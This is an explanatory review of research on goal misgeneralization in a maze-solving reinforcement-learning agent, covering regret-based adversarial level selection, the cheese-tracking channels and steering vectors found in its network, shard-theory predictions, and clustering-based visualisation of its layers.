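The researchers call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. Suppose 1 level in 100 is distinguishing and each solved level is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then scores 0.99 on average. Learning about cheese would add only 0.01, and imperfect training may never produce that improvement. The researchers prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training,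 some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy.

Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets:

regret(π, level) = best return − return of π.

Training now becomes a contest between the agent and an adversary, a second program that selects levels where the agent's regret is high. The agent learns to reduce its regret on those levels. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on distinguishing ones. If the adversary selects only distinguishing levels, the average regret rises from 0.01 to 1, so the mistake is no longer negligible. In the ideal case, an agent that comes within ε of the best result in this contest also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the possible levels. The guarantee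 assumes the agent can see the whole level, and weakens if the adversary misses the worst levels.

The adversary has to maximise regret, not just find mazes with low scores. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected mazes by low score in the cheese game, about 80 per cent of them were impossible to solve for most of the training mixtures. The agents learned almost nothing from these mazes and failed even on ordinary levels. An impossible maze has no regret because the best possible return is also zero.

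The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods of this kind. The first, prioritized level replay, samples levels from the usual supply, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains only on those. The second, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the levels it has kept, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so a single rare level can produce many similar ones. Both methods require a value for the best possible return on each level. The researchers either used the highest return that any earlier version of the agent had achieved on that level or calculated it exactly with a path-finding algorithm.

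The experiments used three games on 13 × 13 grids. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for dishes. The third is a version of keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, or about 1 per cent in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The other combinations failed when distinguishing levels became too rare, because the adversary seldom found one to keep.

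These thresholds depend heavily on the game. In CoinRun, 2 per cent of random coins was enough. In the dish game, the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn about. With a single copy of the dish's position, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low percentages. More training also helped a little. At 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, agents given ordinary training in the dish game gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps did not make ordinary training perform as well as most of the regret-based methods.

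In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. An agent in a maze with many keys and few chests rarely achieves a high return by chance, so the estimate of the best return is too low. The estimated regret is then small, and the adversary does not select the levels that the agent needs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran a test similar to the experiment with fifteen mice. During training, they kept the cheese in the corner except in rare levels, where they placed it within a small region around the corner. They then tested the mouse with cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods sometimes produced a mouse that found the cheese throughout the maze. But when the researchers tried 122 cheese positions in one maze, some of the trained mice did badly at certain positions, which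 a good average can hide.

The method also needs distinguishing levels. If the cheese is in the corner in every level the adversary can produce, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any of them, so training will not correct it. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original supply contained no distinguishing levels. Someone still had to decide that the edits could move the cheese, and the reward had to be correct in the new levels.

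## Inside the maze network: channels that track the cheese

The statistics on the n = 5 mouse could not show whether its network has separate mechanisms for the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues therefore searched the network for activations that carry information about the cheese, then changed them to see where the mouse would go.

### Finding the channels

The researchers studied a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. The game always draws a grid of 25 × 25 squares and fills the space around smaller mazes with wall. Each activation therefore covers about one and a half squares in each direction, so a position in a channel corresponds to a spot in the maze but not to exactly one square.

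Peli noticed that channel 55's activations were positive at the cheese, typically around 0.6, and negative elsewhere, at about −0.2. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They inspected the other channels by eye and found ten more that follow the cheese. The full set of *cheese-tracking channels* is 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

To check whether the network uses channel 55, Peli set the whole channel to zero. This made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to go for the cheese and had no other visible effect. A small effect is roughly what we would expect if ten other channels also carry the cheese's location.

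At this point in the network, an object can affect only nearby activations, because each convolution combines only neighbouring positions. An object in the middle of the picture can affect about 100 of a channel's 256 activations, those within about eight maze squares of it, while an object in the corner can affect only 25. This limit helps with interpreting the edits below.

### Borrowing activations from another maze

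Mini and colleagues then applied the resampling test to all eleven channels at once. They ran the network on one maze but replaced these channels' activations with those from a second maze, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. Over 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

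The difference is good evidence that the network uses the location these channels carry. The 11 per cent suggests that they also carry something else that matters, perhaps the layout of the walls. In 60 per cent of cases a new location changed nothing, perhaps because the other channels still carried the true location or because the new location required the same move. The mouse also ignores real cheese in many places, so it may have ignored the new location for the same reason.

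The 40 per cent figure counts any change of action, so it doesn't measure how often the mouse turned towards the new location. In the paper's examples, when the inserted activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that spot. When they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, it usually went to the top right instead. Real cheese also attracts the mouse less when the cheese is far from the top-right corner.

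A broader check gave a weaker result. For every open square in 30 mazes, the researchers compared the action probabilities with and without resampling, then averaged the differences. As a control, they did the same with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
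| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The averages are small partly because they include many squares where the mouse's choice matters little. The largest mazes have 337 open squares, many of them in corridors. Suppose resampling changed the probabilities at a single fork from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, and changed nothing else. The mouse would then usually go the other way at that fork, but the average change would be only 0.24 per cent.

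The cheese-tracking channels had 70 per cent as much effect when the cheese stayed in the same place, which is harder to explain. If they carried only the cheese's location, that figure should have been close to zero. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the output. This could explain why the effect was larger than in the control, but the channels would still have to carry other information that the network uses.

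### Moving the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues also tried a much cruder edit, setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and leaving the other 32,767 activations in that layer alone. In many mazes, the mouse then went to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The mouse sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese, and was hardest to steer towards spots far from the route to the top-right corner. The researchers had chosen the value of 5.5 by hand, using one maze. Since the channel's usual values are much lower, the edit might show only how the network reacts to strange activations. But the mouse still found its way through the maze to the chosen spot, which a badly disrupted network would be unlikely to do. Resampling, which used values the network had computed itself, also gave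 similar results.

To compare edits, the researchers needed a score for how strongly the policy favours the route to a given square. They could have multiplied the probabilities of all the moves along the shortest path, but this product gets very small on long paths. Fifty steps with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.005. They therefore used the *normalized path probability*, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities:

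P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a path has three steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, and the path's score is the cube root of that, about 0.71. A path of any length on which every step had a probability of 0.71 would get the same score.

The researchers removed the cheese from 13 × 13 mazes, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and averaged the scores. The average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

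These numbers are not success rates, because a path can score well even if the mouse rarely completes it. Suppose a path has 19 steps with a probability of 0.99 and one step, at a fork, with a probability of 0.01. The mouse will take the wrong turn 99 times out of 100, but the path's score is 0.79, which is higher than either average. The score also includes any tendency to go to the target without the edit, so squares on the way to the corner score well anyway. In the discussion of their online write-up, Mini and colleagues roughly guessed that editing about eleven activations in the largest mazes would succeed 50 per cent of the time for the top-left corner and 14 per cent for the bottom-right, but they had not measured either rate.

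Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, although Mini and colleagues show this only as a heatmap and give no average. They conclude that the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the eleven channels. This is plausible, but the edits also imitate cheese poorly, because they set only one activation in each channel and real cheese can affect many. A fairer comparison would resample all eleven channels from mazes with real cheese at the target and measure how much of the difference remained.

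### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers had found another way to change the mouse's behaviour before they noticed channel 55. They ran the network twice on the same maze, with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese and once without. The difference between the two sets of activations is the *cheese vector*:

cheese vector = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start),

where A stands for all 32,768 activations in the layer. As the mouse moves through the maze, the edit adds a multiple of this fixed vector at every step:

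A′ = A(maze, cheese, current square) + α × cheese vector.

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it.

In an invented example with two activations, the starting values are (0.6, 0.2) with cheese and (−0.2, 0.2) without, so the cheese vector is their difference, (0.8, 0). After the mouse moves, the activations are (0.6, 0.5), and subtracting the vector gives (−0.2, 0.5). The first activation now has its no-cheese value, and the second still reflects the mouse's new position.

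When the mouse is at the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the no-cheese activations, because the researchers defined the vector as the difference the cheese makes to the activations there. At other squares, it does so only if the cheese makes the same difference wherever the mouse is. This holds when the mouse is so far from the cheese that no activation depends on both, but it may not hold when the mouse is closer.

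Subtraction cut the median probability of the first move towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 at the decision squares of 100 mazes, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. Random vectors of similar size made the policy incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from just disturbing the network.

Adding the cheese vector made almost no difference. The researchers had first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. Peli then suggested that it represents the presence of cheese at one particular spot. Subtracting it would remove that information from the network, while adding it would only repeat what the network had already detected.

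Transfers between mazes support this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another with quite different walls if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, but generally failed if it was further away. In several mazes, subtracting the vector also produced nearly the same moves as removing the cheese from the picture. In at least one maze it did not, so "hiding the cheese" only approximately describes the effect of the subtraction.

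The edit shows that the mouse can stop responding to the cheese but still navigate and tend to go to the corner. The network could have a separate mechanism for each goal, but a single rough rule about nearby cheese would also explain this result, because a mouse that cannot detect cheese would still go up and to the right. Removing the pull of the corner and seeing whether the mouse still went after cheese would help distinguish these explanations.

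### A vector for the corner

In March 2023 Turner, the Alex who writes as TurnTrout, described a second vector. Peli had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when the maze had an open path to the very corner. Turner therefore edited a maze to open such a path and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. The result is the *top-right vector*. (The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues prints the subtraction the other way round, but the paper's appendix agrees with Turner.)

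Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner, including in mazes where it normally stopped before reaching it. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, adding the full vector had a strong effect, and adding twenty times the vector ruined the policy. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the two effects combined.

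Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. The researchers therefore had not found a way to remove the pull of the corner while leaving the pull of the cheese. This asymmetry is the reverse of the cheese vector's, and Turner could not explain either.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. The network's architecture suggests a simpler explanation. The two mazes differ only in the walls near the new path, and at this layer a change in the walls can affect only activations within about eight squares, so the vector must be zero farther away. Adding it may make the network respond as if there were an open path at that spot, much as a cheese vector concerns cheese at a particular spot. Subtracting it would then have no effect, because the maze has no path there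 to remove.

One of Turner's puzzling results fits this explanation. A top-right vector from a 3 × 3 maze, added in a much larger maze, drew the mouse towards the centre. The game surrounds a 3 × 3 maze with eleven squares of wall on every side, so the maze's top-right corner is close to the middle of the picture. A signal for "open path here" would therefore attract the mouse to the middle of the larger maze, while a general priority for the top-right corner should still have sent it to that maze's corner. To test this directly, someone could open paths in other parts of a maze and see whether the resulting vectors attract the mouse there.

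Turner thought small mazes were harder to influence, both with this vector and with edits to channel 55. Mini and colleagues later found that the average retargeting score fell as mazes got larger. The two observations may not conflict, because squares in a small maze tend to be closer to the route to the corner and would have higher scores even without an edit.

Turner and others later added steering vectors of this kind to language models such as GPT-2, and the technique has since become its own research field.

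### Where the cheese is, or whether to go there

A reader of the team's online write-up asked why it described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. When the cheese moves, an agent's belief about the cheese's location should change, but its desire for cheese should not. Channel 55 changes when the cheese moves, so it looks more like a belief. If so, the +5.5 edit gives the mouse a false belief about the cheese without changing its goal.

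Mini and colleagues gave two replies. Peli said that channels such as 42 and 88 both encode the cheese's location but seem to start different computations, which encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner used "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a location that changes with the cheese's position. Turner was not surprised that one part of this computation just marks a location, because any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not motivations themselves.

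Turner's reply is reasonable as a choice of words, but it makes the claim much weaker. By the same definition, a first-layer filter that detects the colour of cheese would also be part of the mouse's motivation. The reader accepted that changing a belief can redirect the mouse, but doubted that this would work reliably on a more capable agent with complicated plans. Turner agreed and said the project was more about understanding learned motivations than about controlling agents.

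If Peli is right that the channels start different computations, editing them separately should have different effects, which researchers can test. The team found that channel 42 seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while channel 88 had much the same effect as channel 55. They based these observations on examples and did not measure the effects.

The limited spread of information favours the reader's interpretation. When the mouse is more than about eight squares from the cheese, the activations at the cheese cannot depend on the mouse's position, so they cannot reflect how far it would have to walk. That distance affects whether the mouse goes for the cheese, so the network has to combine this information with the cheese's location in later layers.

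A more direct test would give the mouse a reason to track the cheese other than to reach it. Researchers could train a new mouse in mazes with grey walls, where cheese brings a reward, and mazes with green walls, where it brings a penalty. They could then find a cheese-tracking channel and activate it at an empty spot. If the channel encodes only the cheese's location, the mouse should approach the spot in grey mazes and avoid it in green ones, whereas if it encodes attraction, the mouse should approach the spot in both. A simpler version would retrain the existing mouse to avoid cheese and repeat the +5.5 edit. If channel 55 still followed the cheese and the edit now drove the mouse away, the channel would be a location marker that later layers can use for either approach or avoidance. Researchers could also study agents with several goals that share channels, such as one that collects keys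 in order.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested the existing network in mazes without inner walls, with the mouse and the cheese in every combination of positions. Linear probes on almost any layer could detect whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was, and on most layers they made no mistakes. But the cheese clearly changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was fairly close to it. As the mouse got closer, the cheese had a larger effect on activations in the later layers, especially in the fully connected layer just before the outputs.

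This suggests that the network detects the cheese early and everywhere, while the cheese's effect on the choice of move appears late and depends on distance. The probes add little to the argument, since the cheese is visible in the picture. The difference between detecting the cheese and acting on it is more informative. However, the mouse had never trained in mazes without inner walls, and it behaved somewhat aimlessly in the middle of such mazes even with no cheese present. The study also made no edits to the network, so it does not show which late activations cause the mouse to turn.

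### Channels for directions

A follow-up project in July 2023 looked in the last convolutional layer for channels that represent the choice of direction. It started with two mazes that differed by a single wall, so the path to the cheese began with "up" in one and "right" in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. Across rotated versions of the mazes, its activations summed to more than 35 when the path to the cheese led up, and to less than 11 otherwise. Channel 73 behaved the same way for "right", and other channels seemed to represent "left", "down" or a combination of directions.

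When the cheese was in the training region, these channels almost always indicated the way to the cheese. When it was elsewhere, they often indicated the way to the corner. For example, in cases where the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse was at a decision square and the total for channel 73 was above 30, the mouse went right 98 per cent of the time. Going right led to the cheese in 33 per cent of all these cases and to the corner in 65 per cent.

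The project then tested whether channel 121 affects the mouse's moves, using 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so going up is often a mistake in these mazes. Setting the channel to zero increased the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent, so the channel does push the mouse upwards. The edit may not have made the mouse more interested in cheese, though, because weakening any tendency to go up should help in these mazes.

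Channels for "up" and "right" are to be expected this close to the output, because the network has to produce probabilities for those actions. More interestingly, the same channel can send the mouse towards either the cheese or the corner. If the network has separate mechanisms for the two targets, they have at least partly merged by this layer. The cheese-tracking channels mark the cheese correctly even in mazes where the mouse goes to the corner, so the mistake probably arises between the middle of the network and the last convolutional layer. Nobody has yet traced the steps in between.

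The direction signal is also spread over many channels. Setting 16 of them to zero in one maze changed the action probabilities considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Zero is an unnatural value for some of these channels, such as channel 7 in this layer, which normally has a total between about 20 and 55.

### Predictions from shard theory

The project grew out of *shard theory*, the view that trained agents are coalitions of learned drives. Turner listed several of its claims that researchers could test on the maze network. One claim, which goes beyond the behavioural statistics, is that each goal consists of smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately.

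Before the results came out, TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), asked readers to estimate the probability of various findings. The team members had recorded predictions of their own and promised to publish them in a retrospective. The series that TurnTrout collected has four posts, and none of them is that retrospective. However, Turner gave some individual predictions elsewhere:

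| Prediction | Probability given in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt at a top-right vector will work | 30% | It worked |
| Subtracting the cheese vector will work in at least 7 of the 14 other mouse networks | 80% | It worked in all except n = 1, though n = 2 was unclear |

The mouse trained with n = 1 never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no behaviour for the cheese vector to remove. For the other mice, Turner judged whether the vector worked by looking at their probable moves in individual mazes.

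These results show that the vectors were not unique to one network. They are weak evidence for shard theory, because a network with one simple rule about nearby cheese would also have a cheese vector. Based on the theory, Turner also expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, but the regressions gave only weak evidence of that effect.

The main behavioural prediction, that the mouse would sometimes pursue cheese and sometimes go to the top right, was correct. But some readers who answered TurnTrout's questionnaire predicted much the same without relying on shard theory. One expected the mouse to go to the top right unless it was within about five squares of the cheese, partly because convolutional layers can detect nearby cheese in the same way anywhere in the maze. (This reader had talked to the team, which may have influenced the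 answer.) Another also expected the mouse to pursue the cheese only within a certain distance. The prediction therefore does little to distinguish shard theory from ordinary reasoning about the network and its training.

The readers were less confident about how easily researchers could steer the mouse. They gave probabilities from 1 to 40 per cent that editing at most one activation in 10,000 would be enough to send it to a range of chosen places. Mini and colleagues edited one activation in a layer where that limit allows about three. But the question required success in at least 75 per cent of mazes, and the normalized path probabilities cannot show whether the edit achieved that.

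One critic complained that shard theory used words such as "motivation" without defining them, which made it hard to tell what evidence would contradict the theory. The critic added that it seemed compatible with shards being small agents, each with fixed preferences. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision and said this was one reason for studying the maze network.

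## The same maze network examined with feature maps, saliency maps and hand-drawn mazes

Mini and colleagues tested their claims about the cheese-tracking channels by editing activations. Trim and Grayston examined several layers of the same network without editing activations, so their results show how much a researcher can learn from looking at activations and trying new mazes. The work began as a student project at the University of Victoria. According to Trim's later project page, *n dimensional interactive scatter plot ndisp*, Grayston contributed the feature maps, saliency maps and maze experiments. Trim developed a way to view all of a layer's channels at once.

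### Feature maps from two layers

The network's first layer has 64 channels, which respond to walls, paths or corners. None of Trim and Grayston's feature maps of this layer picked out the mouse or the cheese, although both have colours that appear nowhere else in the maze.

In a convolutional layer of the network's second block, several maps were active near the mouse, with the peak slightly below it. (The figure's caption has "cheese" where the text has "mouse".) The researchers could not tell whether the shift came from the lower resolution of these maps. A bigger problem is that the mouse was in the top-right corner of this maze, so the maps might mark the corner instead. Moving the mouse and redrawing the maps would show which one they track. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese in this way when they examined channel 55.

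No map in this layer had a similar spot at the cheese. Trim and Grayston first suggested that the network might ignore the cheese, because in training it always appeared in much the same area. But moving the cheese changes where the mouse goes, so the network can't ignore it entirely. Each block of the network begins with a convolution that has no bypass, so any information about the cheese must pass through that convolution and reach the second block in some form, perhaps spread over several channels. Their other suggestion, that the cheese becomes recognisable only in deeper layers, fits better with the cheese-tracking channels found later in the same block.

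### Fifteen outputs for five moves

Seven of the network's 15 outputs do nothing. Trim and Grayston describe them as a deliberate way to make generalization harder, but Cobbe and colleagues say they wanted the same training code to work for every Procgen game. The software's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists four arrow keys and six letter keys whose effects depend on the game. If the letter keys do nothing in the maze, those six keys and the option of pressing no key account for the seven idle outputs.

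The probability of a move is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that produce it. If the network gave all 15 outputs the same probability, the mouse would stand still 47 per cent of the time. The most probable output may not produce the most probable move. If three "left" outputs have a probability of 0.2 each and one "up" output has 0.3, the mouse is twice as likely to go left as up.

Trim and Grayston made saliency maps for single outputs and, for some mazes, combined them into one map per direction using a weighted sum. They do not give the weights or the formula for the saliency scores. Their reference list includes a guide to integrated gradients, but they never cite it in the text, so it is unclear whether they used that method.

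The missing formula matters because the result can depend on whether the scores keep their signs. If changing one patch of the picture raises one "left" output by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, the mouse is as likely to go left as before. Adding the signed changes gives 0, but adding their sizes gives 0.2, which would make the patch look important.

### Five hand-drawn mazes

Trim and Grayston built a tool for drawing mazes by hand, which let them create situations that the game's generator would rarely or never produce.

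Their first test maze contained no cheese. The probability of "up" was above 80 per cent, which is consistent with the mouse heading for the top-right corner, but also with it simply tending to go up.

In the second maze, the mouse could go up or left, and left led to what Trim and Grayston call "the goal". It went left with a probability of 96 per cent, which a fixed habit of going up cannot explain. They do not specify whether "the goal" means the corner or the cheese, so this maze does not show which of the two attracted the mouse.

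The third maze had cheese at the bottom left, and the mouse moved right with a probability of 69 per cent. The saliency map was bright around the mouse and over a broad area in the top-right corner, but only faint at the cheese. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the network treats both the corner and the cheese as goals and compares how many steps away they are. They also considered that the corner might be a subgoal, and that the mouse simplifies a long route by going there first and then to the cheese.

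In the fourth maze, the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary. It first moved away from the cheese, towards the top right, though Trim and Grayston give no probability for this move. Their description of the saliency map is inconsistent, reporting high saliency near the cheese at first and minimal saliency a few sentences later. Under the first description, the mouse moved away from a cheese with high saliency, which they found odd. But the mouse need not move towards whatever has high saliency. If erasing the cheese raised the probability of "right" from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the cheese would have high saliency because it made the mouse less likely to move right, even though "right" was still the most likely move.

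The fifth maze tested the subgoal idea by starting the mouse at its supposed subgoal, the top-right corner, with the cheese at the bottom left. If the idea were right, the mouse should have gone left towards the cheese. The total probability of "left" was below 10 per cent, while "down" had about 51 per cent, which is evidence against the idea. Roughly 40 per cent remains for going up, going right and doing nothing, all of which would leave the mouse where it was if it started in the exact corner.

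A more basic objection to the subgoal idea is that the network has no memory, so its output cannot depend on whether the mouse has already visited the corner. The training mazes have no loops, so unless the corner is on the way to the cheese, the mouse has to leave it by the same squares it came in on. One step out of the corner, the network receives the same image as it did just before the mouse arrived, and the policy gives the same probabilities. A policy that favoured entering the corner would therefore favour going back into it.

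The preference for "down" has several possible explanations. In the examples in Mini and colleagues' paper, the mouse normally stops short of the exact corner, so it may have been returning to where it usually ends up. The cheese was also below the mouse, so the network may have responded to the cheese's straight-line direction rather than the route to it. Or the move may mean very little. In training, a mouse in the corner always had cheese close by, so the network had never learned what to do there when the cheese was far away.

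### Controls for the maze results

Each of these results comes from a single maze. The probabilities are exact for that maze, because the network always produces the same outputs for the same picture, but they may differ in other mazes. The network reached the cheese in most of Mini and colleagues' mazes, which is compatible with it heading for the corner in a few mazes. The probability of one move also doesn't show where the mouse will end up.

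Trim and Grayston's drawing tool would make most of the necessary controls easy:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| Without cheese, the mouse heads for the corner | Draw mazes where the route to the corner begins in each of the four directions |
| The mouse does not simply prefer to go up | Swap the destinations of the upper and left-hand paths |
| The corner attracts the mouse more than distant cheese does | Move only the cheese, one square at a time, and record the probability of "right" |
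| The cheese influences the mouse's move towards the top right | Erase the cheese and see whether "right" becomes more or less likely |
| The corner is not a subgoal | Start the mouse in the corner of many mazes, with the cheese in different places and with no cheese |

The last control would also help explain the preference for "down". If the probability of "down" stayed near 51 per cent without any cheese, the cheese could not have been the reason.

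A similar check would help explain the bright area in the third maze's saliency map, which might reflect the layout of the walls there rather than the mouse's attraction to the corner. Trim and Grayston could have closed a path in that area without changing the route to the corner. If the mouse had still made the same choice, the details of those walls probably did not matter much. The saliency maps suggested the subgoal idea, but the mouse's moves in the fifth maze were evidence against it.

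### Treating each position as a point

Trim's part of the paper begins with a weakness of feature maps, which show only one channel at a time. An object can look ordinary in every channel and still have a combination of activations that nothing else has. Here is an invented example with two channels, where C is the cheese and M is the mouse:

```
maze           channel A      channel B

# # # # #      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
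. . C . M      1 1 1 1 0      1 1 0 1 1
# # # # #      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
```

In channel A, the cheese looks like floor and the mouse looks like wall. In channel B, the cheese looks like wall and the mouse looks like floor. Neither channel alone has a value unique to the cheese, but the pair of activations (A, B) is different for all four, with wall at (0, 0), floor at (1, 1), cheese at (1, 0) and the mouse at (0, 1).

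The first layer of the maze network has 64 channels, so each position in its 64 × 64 grid becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space, giving 4,096 points per maze. A clustering algorithm groups nearby points into classes without using their locations in the maze. Trim later defended this approach more generally in *Zoom Out*, which defines a concept as a boundary around a region of such a space.

Trim and Grayston examined the classes with two tools. PixCol shows a reference picture next to an initially black picture of the layer. When the user points at a position, every position in the same class turns white, and the user can give the class a colour and a label. NDSP, short for n-dimensional scatter plot, projects the points onto a flat screen and lets the user rotate them. A separate handle for each of the 64 axes proved unusable, so the user selects a group of points and drags its centre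 instead.

With these tools, the first layer turned out to contain classes for the cheese and the mouse as well as for corners and straight paths. The mouse's class needed human help. Its points were far from all the others and from one another, so hierarchical clustering, which builds classes by merging nearby points, left each of them in a class of its own. K-means sorts every point into one of a fixed number of groups, and it scattered the mouse's points among unrelated classes. Trim and Grayston recognised them only by comparing the layer with the input picture. (Here, too, the paper once has "cheese" in a passage about the mouse.)

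The corners were more regular. Every type of corner, such as an inner corner at the top left, had exactly four classes. Trim and Grayston suggest that this is because a 3 × 3 filter can see a corner from four places, and a small drawing bears them out:

```
# # # #
# # # #
# # . .
# # . .
```

The corner is the point where the four central pixels meet. A filter centred on any of these pixels covers all four. Depending on which pixel is at the centre, the patch it covers contains one floor pixel, two side by side, two one above the other, or four.

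One type of corner at first had only three classes. In NDSP, the researchers saw that the algorithm had merged two neighbouring groups, and they separated them by hand. This was reasonable because the geometry predicts four classes. In a deeper layer, where nothing predicts the number of classes, adjusting them by hand could let researchers produce the pattern they expect. With PixCol, the researchers also noticed for the first time that some walls and floors are a pixel thicker than others, because the maze squares do not fit evenly into the 64-pixel picture.

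Training probably contributed little to these classes, because most of them should also appear in an untrained network. The first layer computes each point from a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, so identical patches away from the picture's border always give identical points. Sixty-four filters with random weights would almost certainly give different patches different points. The cheese class therefore shows that the layer preserves the cheese's unusual colour, but not that training made the network detect cheese. Even the scattered mouse points might appear without training, since each filter multiplies the mouse's pixels by different weights depending on where they fall in the patch.

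The distances between classes could still reflect training, if the network has learned to exaggerate some differences and reduce others. Clustering the same maze's activations in a network with scrambled weights would help separate the two effects, but Trim and Grayston do not report this comparison.

### A possible flood fill

In the second convolutional layer, the area belonging to the mouse had grown. One class seemed to extend along a path to the right of the mouse and another along a path going up. Trim and Grayston tentatively suggested that the network was beginning a *flood fill*, an algorithm that starts at one square and marks its open neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it reaches the target. If the network stored each branch's starting direction, it could select the correct direction when a branch reached the cheese.

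However, the mouse's area would grow in any convolutional network, because each convolution combines neighbouring positions. By this layer, one activation can depend on a patch of the picture about nine pixels wide, or three and a half squares in the largest mazes. A flood fill should also stop at walls, but Trim and Grayston noticed that the mouse seemed to push a wall out of the way. Ordinary mixing of nearby pixels explains this better.

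The network also seems unlikely to be able to complete a flood fill in a large maze. A path between opposite corners of a 25 × 25 maze takes at least 48 steps, and the network has only 15 convolutional layers. Later layers can carry information across several squares at once, but each position in those layers covers several squares, including the walls between them.

A direct test would be to add a wall next to the mouse and check whether its classes stop at the wall but continue along the open paths. Researchers would then have to follow the classes through later layers and repeat the test on a network with scrambled weights. Trim and Grayston called the concepts in this layer fuzzy and did not claim to understand them fully.

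Trim later changed the idea to a "melt fill", in which the network also simplifies the maze as it goes, for example by dropping dead ends and straightening corridors without branches, which would reduce the number of steps needed. Trim counted the mouse's growing area as support, but saw a flaw in that it was unclear whether the network stored the cheese's position at all.

### The deeper layer, where the cheese did not appear

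The last layer Trim and Grayston examined was the one with channel 55, where each position is a point with 128 coordinates. Hierarchical clustering put many positions into one large class and each remaining position in a class of its own. K-means and sorting by hand gave no clear results either.

The cheese-tracking channels are in this layer, so the method is at fault for the failure. One likely cause is that an activation in this layer depends on everything within about eight maze squares, and patches that large hardly ever repeat within a single maze. In the first layer, the same small patches of wall and floor occur repeatedly, which produces tight clusters.

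Distances between points can also hide the cheese. Suppose two positions differ by 0.5 in each of the 128 channels. The distance between them is

√(128 × 0.5²) ≈ 5.7.

If one of the positions contains the cheese, and this raises the difference in the eleven cheese-tracking channels to 0.8, the distance becomes

√(117 × 0.5² + 11 × 0.8²) ≈ 6.0.

The cheese increases the distance by only about 6 per cent, which a clustering algorithm could easily miss among the differences between walls and paths. Clustering did miss the cheese here, although it is obvious in channel 55 alone. In the first layer, by contrast, clustering found objects that single channels had missed.

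Clustering points from thousands of mazes might help with the lack of repetition. Subtracting the activations for the same maze without cheese, as Mini and colleagues did to make the cheese vector, would also remove most of the irrelevant differences before clustering. The published pictures may show a different layer from the one discussed in the text. Their captions name a convolution just before that layer, where the cheese may be less visible.

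Trim later made two tools that do not need clusters. The first, rgb-projection, draws a line between two points that the user selects and colours every other point according to how far along the line it falls. For two selected points a and b, this position is

t = (x − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|².

In the two-channel example, a line from wall (0, 0) to cheese (1, 0) gives t = 1 for both the cheese and the floor, so they get the same colour. A second line, shown in another colour, can separate them, but the user has to choose a suitable one. The second tool, the hyperbrush, colours all points within a certain distance of the one the user clicks.

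The cheese also "failed to appear" in the deeper layer with these tools, which Trim attributed mainly to the tools themselves. Trim called the results "too subjective to strongly support any specific conclusion" and wondered whether the clearer images came from a better technique or from wishful thinking.

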